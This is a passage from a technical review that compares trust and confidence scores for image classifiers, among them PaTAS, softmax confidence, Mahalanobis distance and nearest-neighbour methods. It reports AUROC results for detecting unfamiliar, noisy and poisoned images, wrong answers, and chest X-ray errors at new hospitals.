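Each network had one hidden layer of 512 units and was trained on either MNIST's handwritten digits or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in the same format. One test measured how well each score separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using clothing to test the digit network and digits to test the clothing network. Another measured how well each score separated clean images from copies with random noise in some pixels. Monte Carlo dropout used 30 passes per image. The results are averages over three evaluation seeds, so the small spread between seeds doesn't show how much the results would change with newly trained networks.

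Three of the competing scores come from research on unfamiliar inputs:

- The Mahalanobis distance runs from an image's penultimate features to the average features of the nearest class. It gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an image differs from the class average by 3 in one and 10 in the other. The distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2.
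- The deep nearest-neighbour distance runs from the image's features to nearby training features of any class. Unlike the nearest-neighbour trust score, it doesn't depend on the label that the network chose.
- Energy comes from the logits alone.

The PaTAS score in this test includes the network's own softmax confidence *c*. With *K* classes, it is

score = *P* · *c* + (1 − *P*)/*K*.

The trust factor *P* is the trust carried along the path that the image activates, multiplied by the result of an input check. The check compares each pixel's brightness with that pixel's average and spread in the training images. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.865 if *P* is 0.9 and 0.355 if *P* is 0.3.

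### Clothing, noise and digits

These are the AUROCs for detecting each kind of image:

| Method | Clothing, by digit network | Noisy digits | Noisy clothing | Digits, by clothing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (MSP) | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.558 | 0.805 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.621 | 0.545 | 0.834 |
| Evidential network | 0.883 | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.767 |
| Energy | 0.850 | 0.636 | 0.603 | 0.873 |
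| Mahalanobis distance | 0.978 | 0.743 | 0.785 | 0.988 |
| Deep nearest neighbours | 0.994 | 0.588 | 0.625 | 0.973 |
| Input check alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.481 |
| PaTAS | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.835 | 0.781 |
| PaTAS without the input check | 0.896 | 0.639 | – | – |

The input check detected clothing and noisy digits perfectly, but it did slightly worse than guessing when digits were the unfamiliar images. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so even a dim sleeve in a corner is highly unusual. Pixel brightness varies much more in clothing images. If a pixel has an average brightness of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35 in those images, a black pixel is only 0.86 standard deviations below the average and counts as fully normal. A digit on a black background can therefore pass the check at almost every pixel.

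Deep nearest neighbours detected clothing almost perfectly but missed most of the noisy images. Ouattara and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to ignore the noise, which gave noisy and clean images similar penultimate-layer features. This is a weakness if the aim is to find damaged images, but the network still classified most of the noisy ones correctly.

Methods with similar AUROCs can also differ in practice. Softmax and the evidential network both had an AUROC of 0.883 for clothing, but with a threshold set to accept 95% of the digits, softmax would accept 41% of the clothing and the evidential network 66%. PaTAS would accept 14.5% and deep nearest neighbours 1.2%.

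Ouattara and colleagues suggest measuring in advance whether the input check suits a dataset by counting the pixels whose standard deviation is at most half that of the median pixel. The share was 40% for MNIST, 18% for Fashion-MNIST and zero for a dataset of traffic signs, and the AUROC of PaTAS for detecting noise also fell, from 0.972 to 0.835 to 0.545. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the input check by itself did almost equally well on the first two. The count also can't be used to predict that the clothing network will accept digits.

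### Ranking correct answers

On clean MNIST images, softmax and PaTAS ranked correct answers above wrong ones equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.979. This is unsurprising given the formula, because if *P* were the same for every image, the PaTAS score would increase with softmax confidence and give the same ranking.

On noisy images, softmax did better, with an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.895 for PaTAS. Suppose the network reads a very noisy 7 correctly with a confidence of 0.95 and misreads a less noisy digit with a confidence of 0.6. If *P* is 0.3 for the first image and 0.6 for the second, the PaTAS scores are 0.355 and 0.40, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Softmax is the better choice here for a post office that wants as many correct readings as possible. Someone who wants to know whether a scanner is damaging the images would learn more from the input check.

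### What the ablation shows

The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Ouattara and colleagues replaced the input check with full trust in every pixel. The AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.896 for clothing and from 0.972 to 0.639 for noisy digits, both close to the softmax results. The input check therefore accounts for most of the detection, as the researchers acknowledge. They ran this version with only one seed, so its small lead over softmax may be due to chance.

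The paper argues that propagation helps in two other cases. For the clothing network, PaTAS scored 0.781 on digits, while the input check fell to 0.481. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, PaTAS detected noise slightly better than the input check, with 0.732 against 0.723. But PaTAS also includes softmax confidence in both cases, and softmax alone scored 0.805 and 0.700 respectively, so the improvement could come from softmax rather than propagation. Testing a version with softmax and the input check but no propagation would show which is responsible, but the paper doesn't include that test.

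Propagation adds information about the training data. In the experiment with swapped labels, PaTAS gave the affected digit lower trust even on clean, correctly classified images. The gap remained when the researchers used the input check instead of specifying which pixels of a new image to distrust. Trust was then 0.780 for the unaffected digit and 0.499 for the affected one. However, the opinions about the weights apparently still came from training in which the researchers had marked the bad labels.

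The input check also detected the attacker's patch perfectly (AUROC 1.000) without any description of it. That result assumes clean training images are available for comparison. The AUROC fell to 0.73 for one digit and 0.67 for the other when the comparison used the poisoned images instead.

Simpler checks can also find scattered label errors. When the researchers changed 10%, 30% and 50% of the MNIST labels, the network confidently disagreed with 9.9%, 28.8% and 46.1% of the training labels. PaTAS trust stayed at about 0.68 each time. It fell steadily, from 0.951 to 0.805, when the supplied label opinions included the true error rate, but someone who knows that rate doesn't need PaTAS to find it. The advantage of PaTAS is that it can warn of a problem after the training data are gone, provided someone ran it during training.

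### Larger networks in the same test

Ouattara and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with convolutional networks. On MNIST, the convolutional network had 99.3% accuracy, and the AUROC of softmax for detecting clothing rose from 0.883 to 0.967. PaTAS reached 0.991. Some of the advantage of PaTAS in the main table therefore depends on how weak the network's own confidence is as a detector.

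The evidential network ranked correct answers best on this task, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.986 for both softmax and PaTAS. But it was trained separately and made its own errors, which may have been easier to detect. On noisy digits, its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance.

The reversed task was worse for PaTAS with a convolutional network. When the clothing network received digits, PaTAS had an AUROC of 0.201, so it usually gave digits higher trust scores than clothing. The researchers' explanation is that digits activate few features, and their method assigns more trust to the short paths that result. Softmax alone was also far below chance, at 0.281, so the confidence term probably contributed. Dropout was the best of the tested methods, at 0.712. The researchers warn against using PaTAS to detect unfamiliar images of this kind.

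### Benchmarks of misclassification detection

Studies that focus on finding wrong answers give more consistent results. Jaeger and colleagues found that a plain softmax baseline performed best overall across several datasets and kinds of failure. In their medical comparison, Bernhardt and colleagues also found no consistent improvement on softmax. They add that methods with better calibration or better detection of unfamiliar inputs were not necessarily better at finding errors on familiar ones.

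Newer studies have mostly confirmed this for other kinds of data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested networks that recognise actions from video and from the motion between frames. These are the AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Dataset | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
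| HMDB51 | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| HAC | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.801 |

MSP clearly beat energy and the maximum logit on three datasets, and all four scores were almost equal on EPIC-Kitchens. Entropy's results were always close to MSP's.

Liu and colleagues then improved the network and kept MSP as the trust score. They noticed that the network's combined confidence was lower than its confidence from video or motion alone more often when the network was wrong. They penalised such drops in training, and also trained the network to recognise artificial examples in which they had swapped some video and motion features. These changes improved AUROC by up to 1.63% over the best earlier method.

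Nguyen and colleagues tried replacing CLIP's class confidence with one based on a ranking of visual descriptions. For a camel, these might include "humps on back" and "shaggy coat". In the simpler version, if each class has ten descriptions and eight of the ten that best match an image belong to "camel", the confidence in "camel" is 0.8. Another version gives more weight to higher-ranked descriptions.

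On ImageNet, the weighted version had an AUROC of 0.809 with one CLIP model. MSP had 0.794 with plain class names and 0.808 with the average match to the same descriptions, so most of the gain came from the descriptions rather than from ranking them. The ranking looked better on another measure on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, the weighted version accepted 52.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 58.7% for MSP with class names.

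Adding another score to MSP can also make the result worse. When Gogulapati added a feature distance to MSP and entropy, the AUROC fell. The share of CIFAR-10 images he could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5% also fell, from 84.8% for entropy alone to 80.6%. He fitted the combination to predict the probability of an error, which doesn't necessarily produce the best ranking.

### Medical images from other hospitals

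Medical images are a harder test because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and labels. Steinmetz and colleagues (2026) benchmarked confidence scores on medical images under realistic shifts, and Kalita and Singh report that no score was best in all their settings. MSP was therefore not the best in every setting, but this result doesn't give users a better default.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They tested both on X-rays from the same hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks made a separate yes-or-no decision about each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

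When a network reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and site. The researchers compared three ways to detect these false alarms:

- The confidence margin is the distance between the network's output and its threshold for reporting the finding, measured on the logit scale.
- Agreement under flipping measures how little the output changes when the X-ray is mirrored.
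- A saliency score measures how strongly a heatmap of the network's evidence is concentrated on the chest.

The margin was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site, with AUROCs from 0.646 to 0.685. In the sixth, the convolutional network at Stanford, agreement under flipping was slightly better, at 0.616 against 0.607. These AUROCs are low, and in Hanoi, keeping the half of the convolutional network's reports with the largest margins reduced the share of false alarms only from 57% to 42%.

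Saliency heatmaps added almost nothing to the other scores. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a combination of the scores at the training hospital, and their confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUROC from including saliency. In Hanoi, including it lowered the AUROC for the convolutional network by 0.023. A concentrated heatmap was a slight sign of error at the training hospital but a sign of correctness in Hanoi, so the fitted combination gave it the wrong weight there.

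Cutoffs also failed to transfer. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected 0.8% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked X-rays with edema well above those without, so its scores were still useful but the cutoff was wrong. A hospital that adopts such a network needs local labelled cases to set the cutoff, whichever trust score it uses.

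### Where MSP leads and where it doesn't

MSP is still hard to beat by much for ranking an ordinary trained network's answers on familiar images. Entropy and the logit margin usually perform about as well. CANARY, which adds a feature distance to MSP, gives small gains, and perturbation consistency generally does worse.

Averaging predictions from an ensemble, or from flipped and shifted copies of an image, can help more, though it takes extra computation. The score is still the largest probability, but it comes from a better prediction.

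MSP is weaker at detecting unfamiliar images in the small MNIST test, but this doesn't hold everywhere. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh used house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs as unfamiliar images, and attacked CIFAR-10 images with small changes designed to cause errors:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.370 | 0.023 |
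| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 | 0.366 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.875 |

On the unfamiliar images, MSP performed as well as energy and at least as well as the Mahalanobis distance. On attacked images it was worse than chance, and the stronger attack brought its AUROC close to zero. The Mahalanobis distance detected the stronger attack well, but the attacker was not trying to evade it. MSP also does not indicate whether the training labels were reliable.

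### Comparisons still missing

The PaTAS comparison leaves out the nearest-neighbour trust score, so the agreement family is missing. The deep nearest-neighbour distance is not a substitute, because it doesn't use the network's answer. The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles. Ouattara and colleagues did not test DeepTrust because it has no public code.

Kalita and Singh tested uncertainty estimates and agreement under small image changes. Neither they nor Chapagai and colleagues tested a subjective-logic method, so their results can't show how PaTAS or an evidential network would compare on chest X-rays. The PaTAS tests didn't include transformers or networks trained on ImageNet.

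A fairer comparison would apply MSP, the nearest-neighbour trust score and PaTAS to the answers of one trained network, and report separately how well each score detects wrong answers, unfamiliar images and tampering with the training data. Since PaTAS includes softmax confidence, the test should also combine softmax with each of the other scores. For methods that need a different network, such as ensembles and evidential networks, the comparison would also have to measure the whole system's errors.

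### What each method needs

The choice of method also depends on the available data and computing time. On a data-centre graphics card, the trust calculation in PaTAS took 14.8 times as long as the ordinary pass for a single image and 3.7 times as long for a batch of 512. Running PaTAS alongside training slowed training from about 2,200 steps per second to 7, although PaTAS can instead process saved training records afterwards.

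| Method | What it needs | Main question | Cost for a new image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Softmax outputs | Is the answer correct? | Almost nothing extra | Confident errors, especially under attack |
| Energy | Logits | Is the input familiar? | Almost nothing extra | Ranks wrong answers poorly |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout | Is the answer correct? | Many passes, such as 30 | All passes repeat the same mistake |
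| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks | Is the answer correct? | One pass per network | Members share an error |
| Evidential network | Special training | Is there enough evidence for the answer? | One pass | Uncertainty reflects the training penalty, not the amount of data |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average and spread of training features | Is the input familiar? | One pass and a distance to each class | An unfamiliar image has familiar features |
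| Deep nearest neighbours | Stored training features | Is the input familiar? | One pass and a search | Misses damage that the features don't reflect |
| Nearest-neighbour trust score | Labelled training examples and a useful distance | Would the Bayes-optimal classifier agree? | One pass and a search of every class | Distances are uninformative for complex images |
| CANARY | Stored features of correctly classified images | Is the answer correct? | One pass and a search of one class | A wrong answer looks typical of its class |
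| Perturbation consistency | A set of mild image changes | Is the answer stable? | Seven passes with six changes | The wrong answer is stable |
| Input check | Pixel statistics from clean training images | Is the input familiar? | One comparison per pixel | Every pixel is normal but the image is not |
| DeepTrust | Opinions about the data and labelled validation examples | Are the data and parameters reliable? | An extra pass for opinions | Images with the same input opinions get the same trust |
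| PaTAS | Training gradients and opinions about labels and pixels | Are the data and parameters reliable? | About 4 to 15 times the ordinary pass | Low trust in correct answers, or poor supplied opinions |
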